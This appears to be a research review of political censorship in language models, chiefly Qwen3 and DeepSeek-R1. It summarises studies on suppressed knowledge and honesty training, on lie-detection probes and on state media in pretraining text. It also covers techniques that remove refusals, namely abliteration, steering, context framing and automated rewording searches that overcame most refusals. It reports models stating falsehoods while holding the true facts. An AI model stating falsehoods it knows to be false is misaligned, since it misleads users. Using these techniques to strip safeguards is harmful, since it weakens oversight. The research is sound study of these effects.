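If removing one direction reliably ended a model's political avoidance, left its other abilities unharmed and produced accurate answers, the avoidance would be shallow in the sense that an editor could separate it from the rest of the model. None of these studies shows all three results. García-Ferrero and colleagues greatly reduced the avoidance with moderate harm to the model's other abilities, but did not check whether its answers were accurate. Frank checked and found almost no improvement in accuracy.

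Even if ablation removed the avoidance completely, that would not show how easily further training could remove it. Ablation is a precise edit by someone who has already located the direction, whereas training on mathematics, for example, might never affect that direction.

Removing the direction also would not show that fine-tuning had created the avoidance. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction in Llama that controls claims of American superiority, just as the Qwen direction controls the official Chinese line. No known rule required Meta to train that attitude, and it may well come from the pretraining text. A model can therefore have a steerable direction for something it learned in pretraining as well as for something a developer added later. Jiralerspong and Bricken make no claim about the origin of either direction.

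Removing the refusal direction may end a model's refusals but leave the official line in its answers. Some people publish abliterated models, which are copies with the refusal direction removed from the weights. *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) found that the answers of two such copies took nearly the same positions on Taiwan as those of the originals.

Finally, a model that stops refusing may still not know the answer. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a direction in OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B that controls refusals to reproduce copyrighted text. When they steered against it, the model tried to reproduce the text but usually made it up. Qwen3-8B's answers about Pearl Harbor are similarly ambiguous, because the model may never have known what happened in Tiananmen Square, or the ablation may have disrupted its access to the facts.

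## Qwen3: suppressed knowledge and the effect of unrelated training

Testing whether a model lacks knowledge or is withholding it requires a list of true facts and a way to get the model to state them without teaching it those facts. Casademunt and colleagues built such a test for two Alibaba models. Qwen3-32B can answer with or without a reasoning trace, and Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking is a smaller reasoning model that also accepts images. The researchers tried several ways of making the models more truthful, none of which used material about the censored topics.

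### Ninety questions and 1,500 facts

GPT-5.2 wrote 960 questions, 80 on each of 12 subjects, including Tiananmen, Tibet, Covid-19 and the banned spiritual movement Falun Gong. The researchers asked for mostly indirect wording, because they expected models to refuse questions that named a sensitive subject. Qwen3-32B answered each question five times, and GPT-4.1 scored the answers for accuracy, giving 0 for false claims, 50 for a refusal and 100 for a correct answer. The researchers kept the 100 questions with the lowest average scores, with a limit on how many could come from each subject. They tuned their methods on ten of these and tested them on the other 90.

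Because a refusal scored 50, questions that Qwen3-32B always refused ranked behind those it usually answered falsely. Casademunt and colleagues preferred questions that the model sometimes answers falsely and sometimes correctly, since a correct answer shows that it has the knowledge. The scoring didn't guarantee this mix, because a question answered falsely every time would have ranked first. But Qwen3-32B gave many correct answers to the chosen questions and refused only 6.4% of the time, so the test measures falsehood much more than refusal. If the researchers had chosen questions that the model always refuses, they would have expected removing the refusal direction to beat every other method easily.

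The facts came from GPT-4.1-mini, an OpenAI model that answers such questions freely. It answered each question 20 times, and GPT-5.2 split the answers into individual claims. The researchers merged duplicates, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash check each claim, and kept only claims that appeared in at least three of the 20 answers. This left more than 1,500 facts, about 17 per question. The facts for a question about why the police detained Liu Xiaobo in 2008 include that he helped draft Charter 08 and that Czechoslovakia's Charter 77 inspired it.

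Language models did all of this work, so an error they share could have gone unnoticed. Some of the "facts" are closer to judgements, such as the claim that the lack of a transparent investigation deepened public suspicion after a 2019 police operation in a Hong Kong metro station. GPT-4.1-mini itself contradicted at least one fact in 3.9% of its answers, so even an uncensored model would not score perfectly.

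Each version of each model then answered every test question ten times. Gemini 3 Flash identified the refusals, scored the honesty of the other answers from 0 to 100 based on accuracy and completeness, and recorded whether each fact was stated, omitted or contradicted. To combine the ten answers, the researchers counted a fact as stated if the model stated it more often than it contradicted it, so a fact that appeared in one answer and was missing from the other nine counted as stated. This rule suits a test of what a model knows, but it overstates what a user would learn from a single answer.

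Because the researchers had chosen questions that Qwen3-32B tended to fail, they also collected new answers from the unaltered models as a control.

### Facts the models already had

For honesty training, the researchers used conversations on subjects unrelated to Chinese politics, such as preparing for a language exam. In each conversation, an AI gives an answer that may be honest or deceptive, and the user then asks whether the answer was honest. The researchers fine-tuned both Qwen models on truthful replies to that question, all written by Qwen3-32B.

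The table compares honesty training with the other main methods. It shows the share of facts each model stated and the share it contradicted over ten answers. The remaining facts never came up.

| Version | 8B: stated | 8B: contradicted | 32B: stated | 32B: contradicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 26.5% | 43.8% | 68.8% | 22.2% |
| Honesty training | 73.2% | 20.2% | 77.3% | 16.6% |
| Refusal direction removed | 42.5% | 38.0% | 85.7% | 9.0% |
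| Steered towards accuracy | 39.5% | 37.0% | 84.9% | 9.9% |
| Instructed to be accurate | 26.9% | 42.0% | 76.1% | 19.6% |
| Unrelated exchanges placed first | 49.7% | 37.9% | 85.9% | 8.3% |
| Question set in ordinary text, not a chat | 60.9% | 22.1% | 85.1% | 7.5% |

Honesty training raised the share of facts that the 8B model stated from 26.5% to 73.2%. The training conversations contained nothing about the censored topics, so the model must have had the facts already. A Qwen model wrote the training replies, so the facts can't have come from an American model through distillation either. The 8B model had therefore suppressed at least 46.7% of the facts, which is nearly two-thirds of the 73.5% it didn't state before training. It may not know some of the 26.8% that it still didn't state after training, or it may still be withholding them.

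Lucky guesses could account for part of the gain. A model that has learned to admit fault might guess that the police arrested protesters or that human rights groups objected, and some of the listed facts are about as general as these. But guessing should also produce more wrong names and dates, and the share of contradicted facts fell by more than half.

The share of facts stated in single answers also rose, from 14.1% to 52.3%. But these answers were still unreliable, as 37.0% of them contradicted at least one fact after training, compared with 45.4% before.

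Honesty training improved the 32B model much less, partly because it already stated 68.8% of the facts. But four other methods raised that to about 85%, so the high starting point can't fully explain the small improvement. With results from only two models, it's unclear whether this small improvement or the other model's jump from 26.5% to 73.2% is more typical.

*Correcting Suppressed Log-Probabilities in Language Models with Post-Transformer Adapters* (2026) tests for knowledge without asking the model to write anything, by comparing the probabilities it assigns to a true statement and several false ones. The test covers 31 facts on eight subjects that are sensitive in China. An eight-billion-parameter model strongly favoured the true statement that the government deployed troops against civilian protesters at Tiananmen Square in 1989. On the same subject, it just as strongly favoured a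 falsehood over the true statement that China censors discussion of the massacre. The second preference could reflect the training text as well as deliberate political training.

Writing out reasoning made almost no difference to the Qwen3 models' honesty. The 32B model's average honesty score was 42.1 with reasoning on and 42.8 with it off. The 8B model wrote a reasoning trace even when the researchers tried to prevent it, and its answers were still mostly false or incomplete. DeepSeek-R1's avoidance, by contrast, usually ended once it began to reason. Qwen3's falsehoods therefore don't depend on skipping the reasoning, and they look more like a policy than R1's memorised responses do.

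### Fewer refusals, more false answers

To test the removal of the refusal direction, Casademunt and colleagues used abliterated copies of both models that other people had published. In single answers, the copies compare with the originals as follows:

| Model | Refusals | Answers contradicting a fact | Facts stated | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B, unaltered | 17.6% | 45.4% | 14.1% | 17.2 |
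| 8B, abliterated | 0.6% | 57.8% | 24.5% | 26.1 |
| 32B, unaltered | 6.4% | 36.6% | 44.9% | 42.8 |
| 32B, abliterated | 0.8% | 23.4% | 61.2% | 55.2 |

Abliteration nearly eliminated the 8B model's refusals, but the share of its answers that contradicted a fact rose by 12 percentage points. The model probably gave false answers to many questions it would previously have refused.

The comparison also shows that refusals accounted for little of the 8B model's suppressed knowledge, most of which was missing from answers the model already gave. Abliteration and honesty training both reduced refusals to below 1%, but a typical answer from the abliterated copy stated 24.5% of the facts, compared with 52.3% from the honesty-trained copy.

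The abliterated 32B copy became more truthful, which is harder to explain, since removing refusals shouldn't make the remaining answers more accurate. The refusal direction may also have influenced official-line answers in this model. But after abliteration, the copies were lightly fine-tuned to repair any damage, and that fine-tuning could have made the answers more truthful. The experiment can't separate the two effects.

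### Changing the text around the question

Two of the strongest methods changed only the text around the question, not the model's weights. One placed unrelated exchanges with accurate answers before the question, and the other presented the question as part of an ordinary document instead of a chat.

These methods also worked on three much larger models: DeepSeek-R1-0528 (a later version of R1), MiniMax-M2.5 (from the Chinese company MiniMax) and Qwen3.5-397B. Asked in the usual way, they stated 26.1%, 41.3% and 39.5% of the facts over ten answers. With the better of the two methods, the shares rose to 92.0%, 91.7% and 80.5%. So these models also held most of the facts, even though the researchers had chosen the questions because a different model failed them.

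Truthfulness also rose noticeably when the researchers used random chat exchanges that had nothing to do with facts. Casademunt and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit may come from the context being full, rather than from the accuracy of the earlier exchanges, and suggest that models may lose some of their censorship training in longer conversations. Adding exchanges helped up to a point, after which truthfulness declined.

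R1's reasoning traces suggest another explanation, that its answers depend on a judgement about the user, which a longer conversation can change. The traces often referred to the wide range of factual questions the user had already asked. One included the inference that the user was simply curious, followed by a plan for a factual answer. The traces don't show that the censorship training has worn off.

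When the question appeared in an ordinary document, R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 often went on to write more examples of censored questions, each with an official answer and a franker one. The models therefore contain information about which subjects China censors, as well as both accounts of those subjects.

When explicitly instructed to be accurate, the 8B model stated about the same share of facts, but its refusal rate doubled from 17.6% to 35.4%. Other changes of context did not help either, including having the model continue the user's side of the conversation.

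Casademunt and colleagues stress that no method eliminated false answers. R1-0528 had the best result, contradicting a fact in 5.6% of its answers when the question appeared in an ordinary document. That is close to the 3.9% rate of GPT-4.1-mini, which had supplied the facts. The Qwen3 models' rates remained much higher.

### Recognising false answers

If a model has learned the truth but states a falsehood, it may be able to recognise the falsehood when asked. Casademunt and colleagues showed each Qwen3 model its own earlier answers as if another model had written them, and asked whether they were accurate, unbiased and not evasive. They measured balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of untruthful answers a model identifies and the share of truthful ones it accepts. Guessing would score 50%.

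The 32B model scored 86.3%, compared with 91.8% for GPT-4.1-mini on the same answers. The 8B model scored 83.2%, compared with 96.3%. "Almost as well as an uncensored model" fairly describes the 32B model but overstates how well the 8B model did, since it wrongly flagged 29% of truthful answers.

The models did worse when asked directly, in the same conversation, whether their last answer had been inaccurate or biased. The 32B model's score fell to 75.3%. The 8B model's fell to 34.4%, well below chance, because it admitted fault after 51.6% of its truthful answers and only 20.5% of its untruthful ones. So the model could judge text much better when it appeared to come from another model.

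This is good evidence of suppressed knowledge, but a model can also spot a bad answer by recognising evasion or the tone of a government statement, without knowing what happened. The researchers counted an answer as untruthful if it stated no more than half of the facts and scored no more than 50 for honesty, even if it contradicted nothing, so some of these answers may have been only evasive.

Probes test a model's activations for signs of falsehood, so the model doesn't have to be asked for a verdict. Casademunt and colleagues trained their probes on pairs that contained the same statement and differed only in whether the user had asked for accurate or inaccurate information. The probes reached 71.3% on the 32B model and 82.7% on the 8B model.

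Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, trained probes on far more data, about 153,000 conversations. Roughly half contained a statement that the model should have recognised as false, usually because it contradicted something earlier in the conversation. They then tested the probes on answers to the same 90 political questions from five Qwen3.5 models and from Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Claude Haiku 4.5 judged how deceptive each answer was.

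The researchers report AUROC (area under the curve), the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen false answer a higher score than a randomly chosen true one. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. All four types of probe reached at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest, Qwen3.5-2B, where they reached between 0.61 and 0.80. The models' own yes-or-no judgements of their truthfulness had AUROCs between 0.70 and 0.96 on the Qwen3.5 models and about 1.00 on Kimi K3.

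These scores come from an easy version of the task. Hollinsworth and colleagues used only answers that the judge considered almost entirely deceptive or almost entirely truthful, and discarded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Each model's truthful answers also came from only two to 22 questions, so a probe could have done well partly by detecting which question was asked. The researchers reduced this risk by asking after each answer whether it was truthful, and comparing the probe's score for a "yes" with its score for a "no".

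The judge also established only that an answer was false, and no one checked separately whether each model had the correct information. Still, the probes learned mainly from falsehoods unrelated to Chinese politics, and political falsehoods produce similar activations. Ignorance alone wouldn't explain that similarity, since a model that had learned the official account as true wouldn't be expected to process it as a lie.

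Casademunt and colleagues had found that earlier Kimi models scored high for honesty on their questions but showed some signs of censorship. In the later test, the judge rated 10.4% of Kimi K3's answers as almost entirely deceptive, compared with 3.7% for the largest Qwen3.5 model. The two studies' scoring methods differ too much to show that Kimi became more censored, but Kimi K3 clearly gives some answers that follow the official line.

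### Did honesty spread, or did avoidance wear off?

Honesty training could have led the Qwen models to reveal the facts in two ways. They may have learned to be honest in general and applied that to questions about China. Or it may have disturbed their weights enough to weaken the avoidance, in which case almost any training examples would have worked. The second explanation would mean that the political training is fragile even when nobody is trying to remove it.

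The best evidence that unrelated training weakens the suppression comes from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary requests and answers that wasn't designed to teach honesty. Fine-tuning on it also made the models more truthful about China, though less so than the best honesty data. Research on unlearning, where developers train a model to forget something, shows similar effects. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) reports that later training on loosely related or even seemingly unrelated text can bring the forgotten material back. In one experiment it cites, training on subjects such as chemistry restored knowledge about business. The paper finds that similar sentence structure matters more than similar subject matter, so training that appears unrelated to a behaviour may still affect it.

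But the gain in truthfulness disappeared when the researchers kept the Alpaca questions and replaced the answers with ones by DeepSeek-V3.2. The study's main text reports that this lowered truthfulness, while its appendix describes the result as close to that of the unaltered models. Since the questions and the amount of training were the same, this doesn't fit the idea that further training simply wears away the suppression.

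The difference might come from which model wrote the training answers. An OpenAI model wrote the original Alpaca answers, and Casademunt and colleagues suggest that these may have led the Qwen models to adopt "non-Chinese values". That is plausible, given Tang and Yen's finding that a teacher model's attitude to harm can pass to a student through science answers. However, honesty data written by Qwen generally worked better than data written by Anthropic's Claude, and one would expect the reverse if the writer's country of origin were decisive. This result also counts against wear, because a model already predicts text like its own fairly well, so training on that text should disturb its weights less.

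The idea that honesty spread also has problems, because honesty training did not consistently make the models better at judging false answers. Even with the training data that had worked best in tuning, the 32B model's balanced accuracy at confessing fell from 75.3% to 61.1%, because it now confessed to more than half of the truthful answers. It seems to have learned to admit fault more often, not to recognise when it was at fault. The 8B model improved from 34.4% to 63.1%, which fits the idea better.

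*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examines whether the effects of training on harmless text extend to censored topics. The method trains the Qwen2.5 base model to reproduce the post-trained model's activations on harmless text. The match carried over to other subjects but failed on politically sensitive questions about China. Llama-2 showed no such gap under the same procedure.

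This is evidence that Qwen's post-training, and not only its pretraining text, changed how the model processes these questions. It also shows that harmless text did not pass that change on to a model that lacked it. Harmless text may still weaken the change in a model that already has it, as the Alpaca result suggests.

The comparisons between datasets are too weak to settle the matter because they used only the ten questions set aside for tuning. Only one version trained on honesty data was run on the 90 test questions, and its learning rate, which controls how far each example moves the weights, was ten times the default. No version trained on ordinary chat data at that rate was tested for comparison with the 73.2% result.

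A better experiment would train the model on the same conversations with three different sets of final replies: truthful admissions of deception, false denials, and neutral statements. The same model would write all three sets at the same length, and the researchers would train on each at the same learning rate and test each resulting version on all 90 questions. If training on honest replies makes the model more honest about other topics, the version trained on admissions should reveal many more facts than the other two, and the version trained on denials might reveal fewer than the unaltered model. If any further training weakens the avoidance, all three should reveal about the same number.

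## Translation and rewording

Casademunt and colleagues made models more truthful about China by changing the text around a question. Translating or rephrasing the question itself is a simpler test that helps show what triggers the avoidance. A model that has only learned to react to certain words or sentence patterns should answer the new version, while one that avoids the subject should do so in any language or wording.

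### DeepSeek-R1 in four languages

Naseh and colleagues used GPT-4o to translate their 10,030 English prompts into Chinese, Korean and Farsi, gave R1 the translations, and used GPT-4.1 to judge the responses. As before, they counted both refusals and stock pro-government answers as censorship.

| Language | Censored | Share of censored responses that were refusals |
|---|---|---|
| English | 100% (by selection) | 2.70% |
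| Chinese | 99.57% | 0.02% |
| Korean | 81.34% | 0.00% |
| Farsi | 61.16% | 0.08% |

The English figure is 100% only because the researchers discarded every prompt that R1 answered in English. The set therefore excludes any question that R1 answers in English but censors in Chinese, so the table can't show in which language R1 is stricter. R1's answers also vary from run to run, so a second run of the English prompts would probably fall below 100% too, perhaps below the Chinese figure.

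The other three figures are easier to compare with one another, because nobody chose the prompts by how R1 behaved in those languages. For English, the best substitute is R1's censorship rate on a separate set of 2,880 questions, which GPT-4.1 wrote and nobody selected for R1's failures. R1's rates on individual subjects imply that it censored at least 94% of them. The comparison is rough, because these were direct questions and most of the translated prompts came from Reddit and Twitter, but it suggests that R1's censorship rate in English is close to its rate in Chinese and well above its rates in Korean and Farsi.

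In Farsi, R1 still censored about 6,100 prompts. DeepSeek's general training examples were mostly in Chinese and English, so R1 can have seen few, if any, political questions in Farsi. It must have been responding largely to the subjects of the prompts. But it answered the other 3,900 or so, though only their language had changed. R1 may understand Farsi less well and fail to recognise some subjects, or the translations may have made them unclear. Naseh and colleagues suggest instead that the pattern depends on how much of R1's alignment training was in each language. They tested none of these explanations.

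Translating the prompts also changed how R1 avoided answering. It refused about 270 of them in English but only two in Chinese, where it almost always gave the official line.

### Smaller models in English and Chinese

Frank found the opposite change in GLM-Z1-9B, a reasoning model from Zhipu, which refused only in Chinese. The English test had 32 prompts covering eight political subjects, each in four wordings that ranged from neutral to provocative. GLM-Z1 answered all 32, and Frank describes the answers as detailed and historically accurate. The Chinese test had 16 prompts, using the two most provocative wordings for each subject. GLM-Z1 refused three of them according to one of Frank's tables and four according to another. The refusals were on Tiananmen, censorship and Hong Kong.

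The English answers show that GLM-Z1 has information on these subjects, so its Chinese refusals are a case of suppressed knowledge. The sample is too small to establish much about the effect of language, though. A fair comparison sets the 16 Chinese prompts against only the 16 English prompts with the same sharp wordings. If language made no difference, three refusals distributed at random among those 32 prompts would all be to Chinese prompts about one time in nine.

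Pooling results from the eight models in Frank's comparison gives firmer evidence. The models refused six of 256 English prompts (2.3%) and 16 of 128 Chinese ones (12.5%). Even if all six English refusals had been responses to the sharper wordings, the refusal rate for those wordings would be only 4.7%. The models therefore refused more often in Chinese, but every model received the same 16 prompts, so a few unusual ones could account for much of the difference.

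Frank's own work shows how misleading small samples can be. In a first screening with eight questions per model, Moonshot's Kimi K2 seemed to censor questions about China 88 percentage points more often than matched questions about other countries. With 32 questions, the gap was 9 points.

Not all of the increase in refusals in Chinese can come from the mandate. Microsoft's Phi-4 refused none of the English prompts and three of the Chinese ones, the same as GLM-Z1. Frank argues that Phi-4 is reacting to tone, because it refuses only sharply worded prompts, whereas Chinese models refuse a subject like Tiananmen however mildly the question is worded. That difference would help distinguish political avoidance from ordinary caution, but this comparison offers little support for the claim that Phi-4 reacts to tone, since it refused nothing in English and every Chinese prompt was sharply worded.

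### Russian models and political figures

Noels, Bied and colleagues (2025), in *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About*, tested whether models elsewhere behave differently in their home language. They asked 14 models from several countries to describe 2,371 political figures in each of the six official languages of the United Nations, changing only the name and the language of the request. Of the 156,486 responses, 3.3% were refusals.

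Two Russian models, Sberbank's GigaChat and Yandex's YandexGPT, refused very often in Russian, and both refused most often when asked about people born in Russia. YandexGPT also refused often in Spanish. Noels and colleagues think the Russian developers may have tailored their restrictions to a domestic audience.

The Chinese models matched only half of this pattern. DeepSeek and Qwen refused most often when asked about people born in China, but they refused most often in Arabic, not Chinese. The French company Mistral's model also refused most often in Arabic, which suggests that poor Arabic or limited knowledge explains these refusals better than politics does. Baidu's Wenxiaoyan seldom refused to discuss Chinese figures. It was more likely than most models to leave out crimes or achievements that at least 80% of the models' answers mentioned, though its answers were also shorter.

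Some refusals in this study don't come from fine-tuning. Noels and colleagues separated error messages, fixed texts that recur word for word, and refusals that the model appeared to have written itself. Both Russian models often returned fixed texts, which suggests a filter on the server. YandexGPT also wrote many refusals of its own, but some refusals of this kind only state that the model doesn't know the person. The Russian results therefore show that heavier restriction in the home language also occurs outside China, but they provide little evidence about what is in the weights.

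### Two explanations for the effect of language

One explanation is that developers concentrated their post-training examples in a few languages. The avoidance would then be strongest in those languages and weaker in others, depending on how well the training generalizes across languages.

A model's answers may also differ between languages because they reflect the views common in each language's pretraining text. When a model continues a Chinese sentence, it draws more heavily on Chinese documents, which Chinese media dominate. The same effect should appear in models from any country, including those whose developers face no mandate, and in other languages in which a government controls most of the press.

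Comparing models from different companies can't easily separate the effects of training text from those of moderation rules. As *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators* points out, a developer's region influences both, along with the languages its models support. Tracing the training text itself gives better evidence.

### State media in the pretraining text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026), which combines six studies, makes the strongest case for the second explanation. The researchers started with about 730,000 Chinese news items. Some were newspaper articles that followed scripts from the central government, and the rest came from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that teaches Xi Jinping's political thought. The researchers then looked for passages copied from these items in the 189 million Chinese documents in CulturaX,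 a public collection of web text for training language models.

About 3.1 million of these documents, or 1.64%, shared long runs of words with the state material, 41 times the number that came from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who excluded those sites would still keep most of the copied material.

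OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose what they train their models on, so the researchers tested what those models had memorised. They chose 1,000 twenty-word phrases typical of the state material and gave the models the first ten words of each. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, at least as often as they completed common phrases from other Chinese web pages. Messing, one of the researchers, later found much higher rates in newer models.

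The third study, the experiment Fortune described, is the only one that changed a model's training. Waight and colleagues continued pretraining the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, whose original training data included very little Chinese. They trained one copy on scripted news, a second on unscripted news from state-controlled media about similar events, and a third on ordinary Chinese web pages. They then gave every copy the same instruction tuning in English.

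After training on 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave answers in Chinese that were more favourable to the Chinese government than the original model's almost 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no change. The other two kinds of text moved the answers in the same direction, but less. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model and the copy trained on 64,000 web pages both said yes, while the copy trained on 64,000 scripted articles said that China is a democracy.

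This effect survived the English instruction tuning, so an attitude learned in pretraining can persist through ordinary post-training that doesn't address it. The experiment probably overstates how strongly the same text affects a commercial model, because Llama trained on the state material last, and models tend to retain the text they trained on most recently best. Waight and colleagues acknowledge this and present the result as a plausible mechanism.

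The effect also spread to other languages, including English. It was largest in traditional Chinese and Japanese and smaller in Korean, in line with how many tokens each shares with simplified Chinese.

If commercial models have absorbed the same material, their answers should be more favourable to the Chinese government in Chinese than in English. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 the same questions in both languages and translated the answers so that nine research assistants could compare them without knowing the original language of each. The assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions unrelated to China, they chose it 52.8% of the time, about what chance would produce, so the Chinese answers are not simply more positive about everything.

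The last study covered 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the speakers of their national language. Where the press was less free, models from OpenAI and Anthropic tended to praise the government more in the local language than in English. This is a correlation, and countries with a controlled press differ from others in many other ways. China's mandate can't explain the pattern, since the models are American and China isn't one of the 37 countries.

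*Model Audit* repeated the original study's comparison between Chinese and English on nine newer models and found the same pattern. All nine gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English.

### Which explanation fits R1

Waight and colleagues measured how favourable models' answers were. Their results help to explain why models lean towards official-line answers in Chinese, although a favourable answer doesn't always follow the official line. The results don't explain refusals, which the study didn't measure.

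Comparing R1's results in Korean and Farsi can't show which explanation is right. Korean shares more tokens with Chinese than Farsi does, so state media in the pretraining text should affect Korean more. DeepSeek may also have used more Korean than Farsi in post-training. Either difference would make the effect stronger in Korean.

English is more informative because it has an enormous supply of text that contradicts the Chinese government's account, and its alphabet has little in common with Chinese characters. If R1's avoidance came mainly from the views expressed in each language's text, R1 should censor less in English than in Korean. Its rate of at least 94% on the separate English questions suggests that it censors more in English, which is what post-training concentrated in Chinese and English would produce. Waight and colleagues also compared R1 with GPT-4o and found R1's answers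 more favourable to China on 99% of prompts, in English as well as Chinese.

R1's censored answers in Farsi also suggest that the censorship came from post-training. Nearly all of them gave the official line, which the model is unlikely to have learned from Farsi websites. It could have learned it from Chinese pretraining text, but stock answers look more like the result of post-training.

Comparing a model's answers in two languages can hide a strong slant, as a later DeepSeek model shows. In *Model Audit*, DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable to China than its English one only 59% of the time, because its English answers were already strongly favourable. They described China's political system as "whole-process people's democracy". *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models in the same language, and V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both Chinese and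 English.

Chinese text doesn't make official-line answers inevitable either. Frank had people review four models' answers to the 16 Chinese prompts, each used twice, for 32 answers per model. They rated 88% of the answers from Zhipu's GLM-4-9B accurate and none propaganda, but they rated 94% of the answers from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B propaganda. Both companies are Chinese and presumably trained their models on a lot of Chinese text, so their other choices must account for much of the difference.

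The most likely explanation is that pretraining text tilts every model's Chinese answers somewhat towards the government's view, while post-training produces most of R1's avoidance in both Chinese and English. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

### The same request in another country

Translating a request changes its words but keeps its subject. Liu and colleagues instead compared requests for the same task in different places, keeping nearly all the wording the same. Their 216 political requests were for lawful, peaceful help, such as organising a petition or researching a policy. Only the city names and the term for the government differed between versions.

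When asked in English, four Chinese models (Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen3.8 Max and Kimi K2.6) refused 86.1% of the requests set in China, 24.0% of those set in another real country and 28.5% of those set in an invented place. Kimi drew up a plan for a petition in a Canadian city but refused the same request for Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels. American models refused 22.9% of the requests set in China and almost none of those set elsewhere.

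The effect of changing a few place names is good evidence that the avoidance depends on the subject. However, the experiment can't distinguish the models' own behavior from the effects of filters on the companies' servers, so the avoidance may not come from fine-tuning.

When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, the models still refused to help with organising people more often than with expressing an opinion. The difference was 29.2 percentage points in Chinese and 27.1 in English. But the gap in refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad shrank from 62 points in English to about 20 in Chinese.

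In Chinese, deflections replaced some of the refusals. In a deflection, the model neither declined nor helped. For example, it recommended official channels or qualified its help so heavily that little remained. Deflections made up 23.0% of political answers in Chinese and 2.2% in English. Counting them as failures to help widened the gap between China and other countries again, though the gap stayed smaller than in English. The coding of the Chinese answers is preliminary, but comparing refusals alone would overstate how much more open the model was in Chinese.

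This seems to conflict with Frank's finding that models refuse more in Chinese, and with the smaller difference in the same direction that Pan and Xu found. But the studies used different models and kinds of prompts. Frank's prompts were about politically sensitive events and people, so a model could answer them with the official account. A request for help with a petition can't be answered that way, so a model that neither helps nor refuses can only deflect.

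### Refusing often and refusing firmly

Liu and colleagues also tested whether models that refuse a request will comply when it is reworded, using a separate set of 144 requests related to authoritarian politics. They used the same procedure for every model. Whenever a model refused a request, an automated search generated rewordings intended to keep its meaning until the model complied or a fixed number of attempts ran out.

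The search found a wording that got past the refusal for 74.5% of the requests that the Chinese models had first refused in English. Several of these models had refused at close to the highest rate in the study. Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini also refused fairly often, but rewording overcame a much smaller share of their refusals. Across all the models, how often a model refused was essentially unrelated to how well its refusals withstood rewording.

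The 74.5% figure doesn't measure mandated avoidance alone, since models in any country might refuse requests of this kind. Liu and colleagues think weak resistance to rewording is a general property of current training rather than specific to politics. A refusal counted as overcome if a single attempt succeeded, so a person who rephrased a question once or twice would succeed less often, though a longer search might have overcome more refusals. The researchers describe these results as preliminary.

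How often a model refuses is a poor guide to how well its refusals withstand rewording. Suppose one model refuses 80 of 100 requests, and rewording overcomes 75% of those refusals, leaving 20. A second model refuses only 40, but rewording overcomes just 25% of those refusals, leaving 30, which is more than the first model.

The way resistance was measured could partly explain the lack of a relationship between how often a model refuses and how well its refusals resist rewording. Each model was tested only on the requests it had refused. For a model that refuses a great deal, these include many borderline requests, which are probably the easiest to reword successfully, so it looks less resistant than a model that refuses only the worst requests. Comparing the models on requests that all of them had refused would remove this problem.

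## Official positions that remain when refusals are gone

In *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased*, published in October 2026, Ju-Chun Ko tested whether official positions remain once a model stops refusing. Ko compared two open-weight models with their abliterated copies. One is Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, and the other is Bolt, from NVIDIA, an American chip company under no Chinese mandate.

### Scoring a position with yes or no

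Ko used 22 pairs of statements. Nineteen pairs are political, with 16 about Taiwan's status and three about Tiananmen. In each of these, one statement fits Beijing's position, and the other fits either the position of Taiwan's government (formally the Republic of China) or the documented record of 1989. The remaining three pairs are controls about other countries, such as whether Australia's government rules New Zealand.

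Every statement appeared in English, in the Traditional Chinese characters used in Taiwan, Hong Kong and Macau, and in the Simplified characters used in mainland China, Singapore and Malaysia. Software converted the Traditional text character by character, so the two Chinese versions contain the same words.

The model had to answer only yes or no to whether each statement was true, with the question phrased three ways. The score for a pair is the average probability of a "yes" to the Taiwanese statement minus the average probability of a "yes" to Beijing's. Index S is the average of these scores, so it would be +1 for a model that always sided with Taiwan's government and −1 for one that always sided with Beijing.

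One pair of statements is "Taiwan is not part of the People's Republic of China" and "Taiwan is part of the People's Republic of China". In Traditional characters, the original Qwen's probability of answering "yes" was 0.68 for the first and 0.92 for the second, although they contradict each other. The score is the difference, 0.68 − 0.92 = −0.24. In the abliterated copy, the probabilities were 0.28 and 0.77, so the score was −0.49. The copy was closer to Beijing's position on this pair because the probability of "yes" fell more for the first statement than for the second.

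The subtraction matters because abliteration can make a model more agreeable in general. When Ko asked Bolt in Traditional characters whether Taiwan is a country, abliteration raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.22 to 0.51. It also raised the probability from 0.42 to 0.60 for one phrasing of the question whether Taiwan is part of the People's Republic. The paired scores did not support the idea that abliteration exposes a hidden pro-Beijing attitude, which a small pilot had suggested because it detected only the second change.

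Ko, a member of Taiwan's legislature, acknowledges that the reference position is the author's own. Four of the 16 pairs on Taiwan's status also involve opinion or prediction, such as whether Taiwan could defend itself against an attack. Index S therefore measures agreement with Taiwan's government more than accuracy. This matters less when comparing a model with an altered copy of itself, because both are scored against the same reference.

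These are the scores on the 16 pairs about Taiwan:

| Model | Traditional | Simplified | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bolt, original | +0.58 | +0.05 | +0.57 |
| Bolt, abliterated | +0.61 | +0.11 | +0.62 |
| Qwen, original | −0.07 | −0.36 | −0.15 |
| Qwen, abliterated | +0.20 | −0.15 | +0.20 |
| Qwen, abliterated, with a system prompt | +0.97 | +0.95 | +0.93 |

### What abliteration left in Qwen

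Ko also collected 243 open-ended answers from each model. The original Qwen refused in 26 of its answers, including 23 of the 27 about 1989, while the abliterated copy never refused.

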